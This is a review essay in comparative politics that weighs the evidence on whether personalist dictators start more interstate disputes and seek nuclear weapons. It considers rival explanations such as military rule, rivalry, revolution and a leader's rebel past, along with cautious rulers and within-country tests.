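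The study's main finding is that latency raised a state's chance of starting a dispute, and that the effect grew with the leader's score on Weeks's index. In general, the estimated chance of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year rose from 0.015 to 0.021 percent. The proposed explanation is that a ruler who believes his nuclear potential will deter retaliation feels freer to use force, and a personalist ruler has nobody to tell him that this belief is wrong.

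This result is less secure than the link between personalism and latency. The effect of latency is statistically significant only when the score is above about 0.66, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. In one alternative version of the model, it narrowly misses significance even at that level. Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who expects a confrontation may build the plants to prepare for it. The article cites evidence that Iraq's nuclear progress emboldened Saddam to invade Kuwait, which is hard to reconcile with Hymans's view that Saddam had lost faith in the programme.

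### Iran and the countries now debating the bomb

Iran is a difficult case for the theory. Way and Weeks follow Geddes and do not class it as personalist, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, although they note that many scholars would. Singh and Way date its pursuit of nuclear weapons from 1985, when Khomeini was supreme leader, so classing his rule as personalist would strengthen Way and Weeks's result. If his rule was not personalist, Iran shows that a regime with several centres of power can also accept decades of economic cost and isolation for a nuclear programme.

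Iran's later record looks more like a search for latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly, than a rush to build one. American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran halted its organised weapons work in 2003, though Singh and Way count it as pursuing weapons until their data end in 2009. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment, and it exceeded them after the United States left the agreement in 2018. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, though American agencies had said that spring that it was not building a bomb. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, so latency did not deter the attacks and may have provoked them.

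Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2016 that a strong state like Iran was much more likely to get the bomb than Saudi Arabia. But Saudi Arabia better fits the theory's description of a ruler motivated to seek one. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who has concentrated power since 2017, has said that his country would have to get a nuclear weapon if Iran did. However, the reason he gives is the threat from Iran, and a ruling committee in Riyadh would have the same reason.

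Most of the other countries where politicians have openly discussed nuclear weapons since 2025 are democracies that rely on American protection. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told Poland's parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at options related to nuclear weapons, and polls that year found that about three-quarters of South Koreans favoured their country having them. The nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn said at a discussion reported by Russia Matters that a 5 percent chance of an American response may deter an enemy, but an ally needs a 95 percent chance to feel safe.

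These debates better fit a rival theory that explains proliferation by security concerns and does not depend on a personalist ruler. Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state becomes willing to build the bomb when it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection. Farago (2025) compares several countries in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* and likewise concludes that other explanations cannot replace security.

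Still, a country can debate nuclear weapons publicly without starting a programme, and the countries that hold such debates don't represent all those that want the bomb. Polish and South Korean politicians have to argue for it in front of voters, allies and courts, any of whom may stop them. Saddam Hussein told almost nobody about his programme, and inspectors discovered its scale only after he lost the 1991 Gulf War.

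## The case that something other than personal power is responsible

Muammar Qaddafi ruled Libya without effective checks, sent troops into Chad and spent three decades trying to get a nuclear weapon. But he was an army officer, he claimed a strip of northern Chad as Libyan territory, he came to power in a coup that he presented as a revolution, and Western governments were hostile to him. Each of these facts could explain some of his behaviour. If such circumstances often accompany personalist rule, a study that compares regimes may mistake their effects for those of unchecked power.

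### Soldiers without a party

Brian Lai and Dan Slater think what matters most about a dictatorship is whether a party or an army keeps it in power. In *Institutions of the Offensive*, which covers disputes from 1950 to 1992, they argue that military regimes are worse than single-party regimes at building institutions that protect them from challenges at home. A party can keep the elite united and society under control, while soldiers rely on repression. Military rulers are therefore more often desperate and may start disputes abroad to rally support (diversionary conflict).

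Lai and Slater use the same four types as Weeks but make a different prediction. They expect juntas and strongmen to start more disputes than machines and bosses, and a leader's freedom from checks to make little difference. Their counts of all the disputes each country started supported this prediction, as did their counts of violent disputes alone. Military regimes started more disputes than single-party regimes, whether or not one man dominated them. *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016) reports that Lai and Slater also found civilian governments under military control to be as prone to conflict as direct military rule. They concluded that the leader's own military background was not the reason for the conflict.

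Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands fits this account fairly well. General Leopoldo Galtieri took over the junta in December 1981, during a deep recession, and invaded less than four months later. A large crowd protested against the regime in Buenos Aires three days before the landing. The protest can't have prompted the invasion plan, which the navy had begun work on in December, but the regime was already unpopular by then.

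Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, found that regimes at high risk of a coup start disputes as a diversion, but do so less as they strengthen their other defences against a coup. Personalist rulers typically work hard on those defences, so diversion is a poor explanation for aggression by a well-entrenched personalist ruler.

According to Kim's summary, Weeks replies that the crises that might tempt a ruler into a diversionary conflict are too rare to raise a regime's overall rate of conflict, and that military regimes fight more because officers believe in force. Her data also contradict Lai and Slater's prediction that the two kinds of civilian regime, bosses and machines, behave alike. In her pooled comparison, bosses had about three times the odds of starting a dispute that machines had.

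The two studies may disagree partly because they classify rulers differently. *Trigger-happy?* (Siverson and Johnson 2016) compared the two classifications for the years they share. Weeks lists 105 junta leaders and Lai and Slater list 50, but only 16 leaders appear on both lists. Agreement improves when juntas and strongmen are combined into one military group, with 165 leaders on one list, 185 on the other and 121 on both. The classifications therefore match much better on which rulers were soldiers than on which of those soldiers had colleagues able to check them. Lai and Slater also relied partly on Polity, whose ratings distinguish poorly among closed regimes, so they may have missed a real effect of personal power.

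Siverson and Johnson then tested this disagreement with a new measure, how soon after taking office a leader starts his first dispute. Between 1946 and 1999, 509 leaders started at least one. Leaders in four of the five military categories examined did so significantly sooner than leaders of other states, and strongmen were the quickest. Siverson and Johnson expected diversionary disputes to come later, because a new ruler still has time to build institutions, so the early disputes support Weeks's view of officers.

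But bosses were not significantly quicker, which doesn't fit well with the claim that missing checks make civilian rulers dangerous. This may be because a civilian often needs years to escape his colleagues' control. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet party in 1922 and did not dominate its leadership until the end of the decade. If time is measured from when a leader takes office, a boss like this would seem slow even if he became aggressive soon after he gained full control.

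### Dangerous neighbours

A hostile neighbour could produce both a dictatorship and a war. Kim argues that when a country faces a lasting threat to its territory, its government builds a large army and gives the officers money, autonomy and influence. An army strong enough to hold the border can also seize the government. The usual precautions against a coup, such as promoting loyal officers over able ones, are dangerous when a neighbour is hostile. Military rule and frequent disputes may therefore occur together even if soldiers are no more aggressive than civilians.

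Kim's data support the first half of this argument. A junta was two to three times as likely to emerge in a country with a territorial rival as in one with no rival, depending on how he identified rivals. He found no systematic link between territorial rivalry and the other three types.

For the second half, Kim analysed about 850,000 directed pair-years between 1946 and 2000, using Geddes and colleagues' later categories. The table gives his coefficients as odds ratios for starting a dispute, relative to democracies. The model in the last column also allows each pair of states its own underlying level of hostility. It still uses some comparisons between pairs, which a fixed-effects model would exclude, but Kim found similar results with fixed effects.

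| Type | No control for rivalry | Territorial rivalry controlled | All rivalry controlled | All rivalry and pair differences controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Kim concludes that the link between military rule and conflict disappears once he controls for territorial rivalry. That slightly overstates the result from the simplest model, where the odds ratio between juntas and machines falls from about 1.5 to 1.3 and is no longer statistically significant. His conclusion has better support when the model allows for lasting differences between pairs of countries, because juntas are then no more prone to conflict than machines even before he adds rivalry.

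The most striking result in Kim's study concerns civilian personalists, or bosses, who are not its focus. They have the highest odds of starting a dispute in every column, and controlling for rivalry hardly changes those odds. Their odds are about twice those of machines, both without any control for rivalry and in the last column. A dangerous border could explain this difference only if it also made bosses more likely to take power, and Kim found no sign that it does.

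Kim's categories probably understate the gap, because he counts regimes that combine party and personalist rule as machines, which puts some dominant leaders in the group that is supposed to have checks. But his result only partly confirms Weeks's, because his categories come from the same research tradition as her index. His models also don't account for connections between disputes, and her estimates vanished when Minhas and colleagues did so in their network analysis.

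The evidence for personal power is weaker when researchers count all the disputes a country starts in a year instead of looking at each potential target separately. Bosses still start the most disputes, but only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many as machines, and the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

The results for strongmen are harder to interpret. Controlling for territorial rivalry leaves their odds of a dispute unchanged, but adding all other rivalries removes most of their excess over democracies. This could be because strongmen rule in dangerous places or because they make enemies. One of Kim's two lists counts a pair of states as rivals once they have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. If a strongman starts those three disputes, his fourth counts as an effect of the rivalry. Being rivals on this list multiplies the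 odds of a new dispute by almost 50, so controlling for it is close to controlling for past disputes. Kim acknowledges that military rulers may start rivalries deliberately. The excess for bosses remains under the same control, which makes it more convincing.

Kim also separated territorial disputes from other disputes. Juntas and strongmen started more territorial disputes than machines did, but not more non-territorial ones, as one would expect if borders were the reason. Bosses, the civilian personalists, started more disputes than machines only when territory was not at issue. So whatever makes civilian personalists aggressive doesn't seem to be limited to territory.

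Monarchies, which Weeks left out, were the least likely to start disputes, about one-sixth as likely as bosses to do so. Kim suggests that royal families share power through consultative councils.

### Revolution

Revolutions often lead to wars, and political scientists have mostly explained this through relations between states. A revolution can alarm neighbours, who fear it will spread, or tempt them to attack while the new government is weak. Iraq invaded Iran the year after Iran's 1979 revolution. Revolutions also destroy parties, courts and armies that might have restrained a leader. They could therefore produce both personalist rule and war without one causing the other.

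In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Jeff Colgan and Weeks tested this by comparing revolutionary states with one another. Nicaragua's 1979 revolution, for example, gave power to a nine-member Sandinista directorate, while Libya's 1969 revolution ended with Qaddafi in sole control. If revolution alone were responsible, both kinds of government should lead to conflict equally often, but the personalist ones did so more often.

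They see two separate effects because a revolution changes both who leads a country and what the leader is free to do. It tends to promote people who want to overturn the existing order and will take large risks to do so. If it ends in personalist rule, it also removes those who could overrule or dismiss the leader. Members of a revolutionary committee may be just as ambitious, but each has to persuade the others.

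Suppose, hypothetically, that an ordinary country has a 4 percent chance of starting a dispute in a given year. After a revolution, the chance is 8 percent under collective rule and 16 percent under a personalist ruler. If half of all revolutions lead to collective rule and half to personalist rule, the average chance after a revolution is 12 percent, 8 points above the ordinary level. The rise would have been 4 points even if every revolution had led to collective rule, and personalist rule adds the other 4.

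The same numbers illustrate why studies of personalist rulers must account for revolution. Suppose personalist rule had no effect, and every revolutionary state had a 12 percent chance and every other state a 4 percent chance. If 40 percent of personalist regimes and 10 percent of other regimes came from revolutions, the averages would be 7.2 and 4.8 percent. Personalist regimes would look 50 percent more aggressive, even though personalist rule had no effect. Comparing only revolutionary states removes this distortion, but a difficulty remains, because the most ruthless revolutionaries may be the most likely to gain sole control.

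### A rebel past

Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz trace the desire for nuclear weapons to what leaders did before they took office. They define a former rebel as anyone who took part in an effort to overthrow a government. They argue that former rebels have seen how easily governments fall, value independence and distrust allies' promises. They also argue that former rebels tend to underestimate the cost of a nuclear programme because they have taken a great risk and survived it. Mao, one of their examples, argued in 1958 that other countries would not take China seriously until it had the bomb.

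*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) studies individual leaders rather than countries. Of 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, 41 in 16 countries pursued nuclear weapons, and the paper lists 29 of those 41 as former rebels. In the 1980s, former rebels pursued nuclear weapons in 8.4 percent of their years in office, compared with 2.2 percent for other leaders. With other factors held constant, former rebels were 6.4 times as likely as other leaders to pursue them. Arms Control Wonk reported a smaller, fivefold difference.

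The absolute probabilities in their model deserve less trust than the comparison between former rebels and other leaders. The model gives West Germany a 28 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in 1974 under Helmut Schmidt and a 76 percent chance under a former rebel, although the country had an American security guarantee and no weapons programme.

The rebel category is also very broad. It includes Saddam and Qaddafi, but also David Ben-Gurion and the French politicians of the 1950s who had opposed the German occupation. France and Yugoslavia account for 14 of the 29 rebels. In both countries a whole generation of politicians had fought in the same war, so a rebel past may partly indicate which country a leader governed and when. The link remains when Fuhrmann and Horowitz remove both countries, and when they compare leaders only with others from their own country, although the second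 test uses just 621 of 6,949 observations. It also remains when they count only the start of programmes.

Their most relevant model for the debate about personal power includes both a leader's rebel past and whether the regime is personalist. The coefficient for a rebel past is 1.98, which is an odds ratio of about 7 (95 percent range roughly 2.6 to 20). The coefficient for a personalist regime is 1.05, which is an odds ratio of 2.9 (0.9 to 9.3). The second result misses the usual standard for significance, but an estimate that the odds nearly triple is hardly evidence that regime type is irrelevant. The model also controls for alliances, trade and treaty membership, which a personalist ruler may influence, so it could understate his effect.

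Fuhrmann and Horowitz find that former rebels are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons even when personalist regimes are excluded. Yugoslavia after Tito is an extreme example of a non-personalist regime led by former rebels, who took one-year turns as president. A rebel past therefore can't be just another sign of unchecked power. But some of the effect that Way and Weeks attribute to personalist rule may come from the rebels who so often establish it.

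Weeks can accept much of this, since she has always said that personalist regimes tend to select violent and ambitious leaders. The rebel result does little to weaken the claim that personalist regimes are more dangerous than others, but it is a serious problem for her theory's claim that the same leader would have behaved better with colleagues who could remove him.

### Being a target

Madison Schramm asks why democracies attack personalist rulers. She estimates that democracies are two to three times more likely to target countries under such rulers, but other autocracies are no more likely to do so. If personalist rulers provoked everyone, other autocracies should target them more often too. Schramm infers that something about democracies makes them especially hostile to personalist rule.

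Her explanation is that people more readily blame an individual than a group, and give more weight to information about a person than to abstract facts. A dictator, unlike a ruling party, is a single person they can focus on. Leaders of liberal democracies also define themselves partly against dictators, with Hitler as the model, so they see a personalist opponent as a threat to what they stand for. In Macdonald's account of the book, the usual result is anger, which makes people more willing to take risks, whereas fear makes them more careful. According to a note on the book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the anger and the mental shortcuts reinforce each other.

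A ruler can attract this hostility without having much personal power. Schramm began thinking about the subject after seeing a billboard in New York of Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, in front of a mushroom cloud. Ahmadinejad was the public face of the regime, but the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final say on nuclear policy.

One of her main cases is the Suez crisis of 1956, when British and American leaders fixated on Nasser's personal traits. Britain and France attacked Egypt together with Israel after he nationalised the canal. The American government opposed the attack and helped force them to withdraw, so a low opinion of a ruler doesn't automatically lead to war. Her other case is the long American preoccupation with Saddam, from the Gulf War of 1991 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, though his invasion of Kuwait justified some of it.

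If Schramm is right, a personalist ruler may want nuclear weapons because he is in more danger. Suppose two rulers have the same attitude to risk, and each would suffer a loss of 100 if a democracy attacked. A nuclear arsenal would prevent 80 percent of attacks, and building it would be equivalent to a loss of 12. The first ruler leads a party regime and faces a 10 percent chance of attack over 20 years. The arsenal would reduce his expected loss by 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8, so he doesn't build it. The second is a personalist who faces a 25 percent chance of attack. The arsenal would reduce his expected loss by 20, so he builds it. A cautious ruler in his position would want it even more, because the arsenal acts as insurance.

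The same danger could also make him start more disputes, even if he has no unusual appetite for risk. If he expects an attack, he may mobilise his army or make a threat first, and researchers will then record him as the initiator.

The statistical evidence for Schramm's starting point is mixed, however. Reiter and Stam found that the personalist rulers were the challengers, and Peceny and Butler found that other autocracies, as well as democracies, targeted them more often. These studies used different comparisons and older data, so they don't refute her, but they leave open whether democracies are reacting to a ruler's image or to his behaviour. Her argument also can't explain why Saddam invaded Iran or Amin invaded Tanzania, since neither faced an imminent attack from a democracy.

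### Confounders and pathways

A rival cause weakens the case against personal power only if it is a confounder, something that produces both personalist rule and risky behaviour. A pathway, which is a step by which personalist rule produces that behaviour, does not weaken the case. Fuhrmann and Horowitz explain the difference with studies of how party loyalty affects voting in the United States. Researchers should control for race, because it influences both party choice and the vote. Controlling for how people intend to vote five minutes before entering the booth would be a mistake, because party loyalty affects the vote by shaping that intention.

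Suppose a country's yearly chance of starting a dispute is 2 percent under party rule and 4 percent under a personalist ruler. If a contested border caused both the personalist rule and the extra disputes, restoring party rule would leave the risk at 4 percent. If the ruler's power made other governments hostile, and their hostility led him to start disputes, restoring party rule would return the risk to 2 percent. But in this second case, a study that compared only regimes facing equal hostility would find no effect of personal power.

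Military rule is best treated as a confounder. Officers may become personalist rulers because they command troops, and they may start disputes because they trust force or lack a party. Comparing civilian regimes with each other removes that problem, so the gap between civilian regimes with personalist rulers (bosses) and those without (machines) is better evidence about personal power than any finding about military personalist rulers (strongmen). Revolution is also a confounder, so Colgan and Weeks compare revolutionary states with one another.

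Rivalry can be a confounder, as when a border dispute existed before the ruler took power, or a pathway, as when he created the dispute. Kim's results make confounding by rivalry unlikely for bosses but leave it possible for strongmen.

If the hostility that Schramm describes is a response to how a leader rules, personal power would still lead to more conflict and more nuclear programmes, but partly because of how other governments react. The record would then be weaker evidence of the leader's own willingness to take risks.

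A leader's rebel past is the most troublesome confounder, because it belongs to the same person whose power researchers want to study. But that past is fixed, so it alone can't explain any change in Saddam's behaviour between the month before he purged his party and the month after.

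## The case that many personalist rulers are cautious

Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years after winning its civil war and never took the country into a war with another state. Alfredo Stroessner ruled Paraguay for 34 years and also never went to war with another state. If unchecked power makes rulers reckless, we need to explain why rulers like these avoided war. One explanation is that a ruler who wants above all to stay in power has good reasons to avoid war.

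### How the wish to survive can discourage war

To fight a war, a ruler has to give his generals weapons, realistic training and the freedom to coordinate, and they need the same things to stage a coup. If he loses, a foreign army may reach his capital. He may also gain little from victory, because he already controls the country's wealth and has no election to win.

Even a small risk of death can outweigh a likely victory. Suppose a ruler expects 20 more years in power, values each year at 1, and counts being killed as a further loss of 20, so that being overthrown and killed would be a loss of 40. He has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and victory would be worth 3. If he loses, he has a 12.5 percent chance of being overthrown and killed. That figure is the share of defeated personalist leaders who lost office within two years. His expected gain is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and his expected loss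 is 0.4 × 0.125 × 40 = 2, so he stays at peace.

Croco and Weeks's *War outcomes and leader tenure* counts against this argument. It shows that if an autocrat is hard to remove, how long he stays in power doesn't depend on the results of his wars. If the ruler in the example would have faced the same 12.5 percent risk in peacetime, fighting doesn't add to it. The argument then depends on the few wars that end in conquest.

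War may even make a coup less likely, because it keeps the army busy abroad. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, cites research in which conflict between states cut the risk of a coup by about 60 percent, and a six-year conflict cut it by 80 percent. Saddam Hussein faced no coup attempts during his war with Iran, although Iraq had seen eight in the previous 30 years. At that rate, Iraq could have expected about two attempts in eight years of war, with about a 12 percent probability of none, so their absence could be chance. The 60 and 80 percent figures may also be misleading, since rulers who fear their officers most may avoid war altogether.

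Rulers who split up their armed forces to prevent a coup have less need of a diversionary dispute, and Powell argues that they are also less able to fight one. He also expects extra military spending to reduce an autocrat's incentive to start such a dispute, because much of the money pays for allowances that keep officers loyal and adds little to the army's strength. Avoiding disputes is a sign of caution only when the ruler lacks the incentive to fight, because a ruler who lacks the ability may just be waiting for a better army.

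### Peace between personalist rulers

In *Dictatorial Peace?*, Peceny and colleagues found that no two personalist dictatorships had gone to war with each other since 1945. No two military regimes had done so either, so the result isn't unique to personalist regimes. Of the three types of regime studied, only single-party regimes had fought each other, as China and Vietnam did in 1979.

The absence of wars between personalist regimes is weaker evidence of caution if few pairs of them could have fought one. Weeks's data include 1,328 country-years of personalist rule over 54 years, or about 25 regimes at a time, which form 300 pairs. Most of these states were too weak to fight far from home. Paraguay, for example, could not have attacked Zaire. If one pair in ten shared a border and each of those 30 pairs had a 0.1 percent yearly risk of war, we would expect only 1.6 wars in the whole period,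 with about a one in five chance of none. The border share and the yearly risk are invented, but they show that a record of no wars may prove little.

Personalist pairs were also no less likely to have militarized disputes than pairs of different regime types. Weak armies could explain why these disputes did not become wars. Distance explains this less well, because states too far apart to fight rarely have disputes.

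The record also depends on what counts as a war. Qaddafi's Libya fought Chad in 1986 and 1987, when Hissène Habré ruled Chad through a feared personal security service. The Correlates of War Project currently lists this as a war between states, and Habré fits the definition of a personalist ruler about as well as Qaddafi does.

Single-party regimes had the opposite record. They fought some wars with each other but had fewer disputes than mixed pairs once Peceny and his colleagues accounted for other factors. Using newer data, Perry similarly found that two states with strong ruling parties were 44 percent less likely to have a dispute than two states whose parties differed in strength. Personalist rulers therefore look more peaceful than single-party regimes if we count wars, but less peaceful if we count disputes. Disputes are better evidence because there are so many more of them.

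Ishiyama, Conway and Haggans (2008) offer better support for the cautious view in *Is there a monadic authoritarian peace*. They studied 101 states between 1980 and 2002 and recorded whether each was the first to use violent force in a dispute in a given year, which excludes threats. The odds ratio for personalist regimes was 0.98, or practically no difference. However, the standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 0.5 to 2.1, so personalist rule could have halved the odds or doubled them.

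The result also depends on the comparison group. Ishiyama and colleagues put single-party regimes in a separate category, so they compared personalist regimes mainly with military ones, which Weeks found to be belligerent too. Personalist regimes' odds were about 1.13 times those of single-party regimes. The model didn't account for hostile neighbours or military strength.

### Five rulers and their restraints

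Geddes and colleagues classify Franco's Spain, António Salazar's Portugal and Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire as personalist. They classify Stroessner's Paraguay and Anwar Sadat's Egypt as hybrids with party and military features.

Franco wanted more territory, but Spain was too poor to fight a war for it. In June 1940, as France collapsed, his troops occupied the international city of Tangier. That October he met Hitler and asked for French Morocco, along with large supplies of food, fuel and weapons, in return for joining the war. Hitler refused. Civil war had ruined Spain, which relied on imported grain and oil that the British navy could cut off. Franco sent about 45,000 volunteers to fight the Soviet Union but kept Spain itself out of the war. A ruling committee in Madrid would have faced the same shortages, so his restraint is weak evidence about the effects of personal rule.

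Salazar, who governed Portugal from 1932 to 1968, already had the empire he wanted. He stayed neutral in the Second World War and let the Allies use bases in the Azores. When India invaded Goa in December 1961, he ordered the hopelessly outnumbered garrison to fight to the death, but its governor surrendered within two days. Salazar also fought independence movements in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique for years. A count of wars between states excludes these colonial wars, so it makes him look much more peaceful than he was.

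Stroessner's Paraguay lay between Brazil and Argentina, which had crushed it in a war in the 1860s. In 1965 Brazilian troops occupied a disputed strip near the Guaíra waterfalls. Stroessner's government protested and then negotiated, and Paraguay and Brazil later built a shared dam that flooded the area. He also sent a small contingent to join the American-led intervention in the Dominican Republic. He was right to regard his army as a danger, since one of his generals, Andrés Rodríguez, overthrew him in 1989.

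Mobutu at first wanted a capable army. Powell recounts that Mobutu raised military spending after taking power in 1965 and sent hundreds of officers to Western military schools. Then the high command forced him to withdraw his choice of prime minister, and he began building rival units to watch one another. In 1977 the air force accidentally bombed its own ground troops shortly before rebels invaded from Angola. Moroccan soldiers had to rescue him, and French and Belgian paratroopers had to rescue him again the next year.

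Mobutu was willing to use force abroad despite his army's weakness. He sent troops into Angola's civil war in 1975, and they fared badly. In 1997 the army he had weakened to prevent a coup could not stop rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda from driving him from power.

Sadat used his freedom for both war and peace. In October 1973 he attacked Israel, aiming to seize a strip of the Sinai and restart negotiations. He fought a four-day border war with Libya in July 1977. That November he flew to Jerusalem, and his foreign minister resigned in protest. A leader who needed his colleagues' consent might never have made the trip. Sadat signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979, and soldiers assassinated him at a military parade in 1981.

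Age may help explain why some personalist rulers were among the most peaceful. Franco, Salazar and Stroessner all governed into their late seventies or beyond, and *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* found that the relative risk of conflict falls as personalist rulers grow older. But reckless rulers may also lose power early, so that those who grow old in office are mostly the careful ones.

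### Rulers who gave up nuclear weapons

Some personalist rulers also stepped back from nuclear weapons. According to the physicist who led Spain's secret project, Franco shelved it in 1966 because he feared American sanctions. Park Chung-hee, who gave himself sweeping powers in South Korea in 1972, started a weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division from his country. He cancelled the purchase of a French plutonium plant in 1976, when American officials warned that he could lose their support over it. Both men depended on the United States and were vulnerable to its pressure, but Qaddafi had no such patron when he gave up Libya's programme.

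Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev inherited about 1,400 Soviet warheads in 1991 and sent the last of them to Russia in 1995. Moscow controlled their use, so he gave up less than it might seem. He also fought no war with a neighbour in almost three decades as president, even though Kazakhstan combined personalist rule with a large ethnic minority. An essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Policy World Meets Academia* warned that this combination made conflict near Russia's borders considerably more likely.

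### Committees that gambled

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 was a disastrous gamble, and no single ruler chose it. Military chiefs and ministers settled on war in a series of conferences that autumn, and Emperor Hirohito approved it. The United States had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil until it cut off sales that summer, and it produced more than ten times as much steel as Japan. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could run wild for only six months or a year.

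These leaders could remove one another. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe resigned in October 1941 after the army refused to withdraw from China, a step that might have secured a settlement. His successor, Hideki Tojo, fell in 1944 after the loss of Saipan. Answering to insiders pushed Japan's politicians toward war because the most powerful insiders were officers who preferred it. Weeks's theory allows for this, since she classes Japan as a junta.

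The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan fits her theory less well. Brezhnev's regime was a civilian machine, and its Politburo approved the invasion in December 1979 despite the doubts of the chief of the general staff. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died before the withdrawal in 1989. A small group around the ailing Brezhnev drove the decision, so his other colleagues weighed it less carefully than the theory predicts.

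### What counterexamples can show

None of these cases refutes the claim that personalist rulers are more likely to start wars on average. Suppose a party regime has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a war in any year and a personalist ruler has a 1.5 percent chance. Over 15 years in power, about 7 in 100 party regimes and 20 in 100 personalist rulers would start at least one war. About 80 of the 100 personalist rulers would therefore never start one, even though their annual risk is three times as high.

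Anyone looking for peaceful dictators would therefore find plenty. In this example, five personalist rulers picked at random would all be peaceful about 32 percent of the time. If personalist rulers were no more dangerous than party regimes, that would happen about 69 percent of the time. If all five turned out to be peaceful, that would favour equal risk over higher risk by only about two to one, and five rulers chosen because they were peaceful would be no evidence about the average risk.

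Counterexamples do rule out the stronger claim that personal rule is enough to make a leader aggressive. Researchers can also use them to identify conditions to add to their models, such as dependence on foreign supplies. And if most personalist rulers never start a war, knowing that a ruler is personalist is a poor basis for predicting what he will do.

### A higher average or a wider spread

Sadat's career suggests that personal rule may widen the range of behaviour, producing more leaders who are reckless and more who are unusually conciliatory, because nobody moderates what the ruler wants. This could raise the number of wars even if personalist rulers were, on average, no more aggressive than other leaders.

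Suppose potential leaders' willingness to fight follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them score between −1 and 1. A country goes to war if the decision-maker scores above 2. A ruler deciding alone would do so 2.3 percent of the time. Now suppose nine people decide by averaging their views, and any two members' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of their average is

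√(0.5 + 0.5/9) ≈ 0.75

and it exceeds 2 only about 0.4 percent of the time. The lone ruler goes to war about six times as often, though the average willingness is the same. He is also about six times as likely to score below −2 and make an extraordinary offer of peace. Committees don't always average their members' views, of course. Japan's leaders could not make peace on terms the army rejected.

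Counting wars can't distinguish between these explanations, because a higher average and a wider spread would both produce more wars. *Checks and Balances* offers a partial test. It finds that willingness to use force varies a great deal among both bosses and machine leaders, and leans toward the low end in both groups. This supports the view that many civilian personalists are cautious by temperament. But it also finds that willingness affects disputes in machines as well as under bosses, which gives no sign that behaviour varies more under bosses.

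A better test would count each ruler's disputes, adjust for his neighbours and time in office, and measure how much rulers differ beyond chance. If every ruler in a group had the same underlying rate of two disputes a decade, chance alone would give the ten-year counts a variance (a measure of spread) of about 2. If half had a rate of 0.5 and half a rate of 3.5, the average would still be 2, but the variance would be 4.25. Researchers could compare the variance beyond chance in personalist and party regimes. They would also need to count peaceful initiatives, such as treaties and withdrawals from disputed land, because dispute counts can't distinguish rulers who only avoid disputes from those who actively pursue peace.

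Natural deaths in office would provide a stricter test, because their timing has little to do with foreign policy. If personal rule widens the range of foreign policy behaviour, a country's behaviour should change more, in either direction, when one personalist ruler succeeds another than when a party replaces its leader. Egypt fits that prediction. Nasser died of a heart attack in 1970, and within nine years Sadat had expelled Egypt's Soviet military advisers, attacked Israel and made peace with it.

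## Whether countries become more aggressive as a ruler gains personal power

If a ruler's personal power makes a country more aggressive, the country should start more disputes in years when its ruler has more personal power. Comparing a country with itself over time is a stronger test than comparing it with other countries, because lasting features of the country, or of a ruler who stays in office, can't explain a change in its behaviour.

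### Wright's re-test

Joseph Wright ran this test in his 2021 article comparing the yearly personalism score with older typologies. He estimated how well the score and, separately, Jessica Weeks's index predict who starts disputes. Both measures run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient below compares the most personalist rule possible with the least.

| Measure | Pooled coefficient | Odds ratio | Within-pair coefficient | Odds ratio |
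|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks's index | 1.08 | 2.9 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Yearly score | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.39 | 1.5 |

In the pooled comparison, the yearly score does at least as well as Weeks's index, so the finding that personalist countries start more disputes doesn't depend on her way of measuring personalism. But in the within-pair comparison, Weeks's index keeps all of its effect, while the coefficient for the yearly score falls by almost three-quarters.

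That smaller coefficient, 0.39, has a standard error of 0.34, which gives an approximate 95 percent interval of −0.28 to 1.06, or 0.76 to 2.9 as odds ratios. The data are therefore compatible with a small decrease in the odds, no effect, or a near tripling of the odds. If personal power made no difference, a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in four.

The interval excludes 1.39, the yearly score's pooled coefficient, so if the score is accurate, much of the pooled effect must come from lasting differences between countries. The interval still includes a moderate effect. In Weeks's within-pair model, the gap between bosses and machines was 0.48, close to the middle of Wright's range, although that gap compares two group averages rather than the two ends of a scale.

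A test this imprecise would often miss a real effect. If the true coefficient were 0.5, which would raise the odds by about 65 percent, a test with a standard error of 0.34 would produce a significant result only about 31 percent of the time. The true coefficient would have to be about 0.95 for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. Wright's result therefore fails to confirm the theory on its most demanding test, but it is far from refuting it.

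Few rulers move from one end of the scale to the other. If a ruler rises from 0.3 to 0.6, his odds of starting a dispute would increase by 12 percent with a coefficient of 0.39, and by 37 percent with a coefficient of 1.06. A 1 percent yearly risk of starting a dispute with one neighbour would become roughly 1.1 or 1.4 percent.

### A weaker effect or a noisier measure

These results may mean either that personal power matters less than the pooled studies implied or that the yearly score measures short-run changes in power too inaccurately to reveal their effect. If only about 35 percent of the score's variation within pairs reflected real changes in power, a true effect of 1.12 would show up as 0.39.

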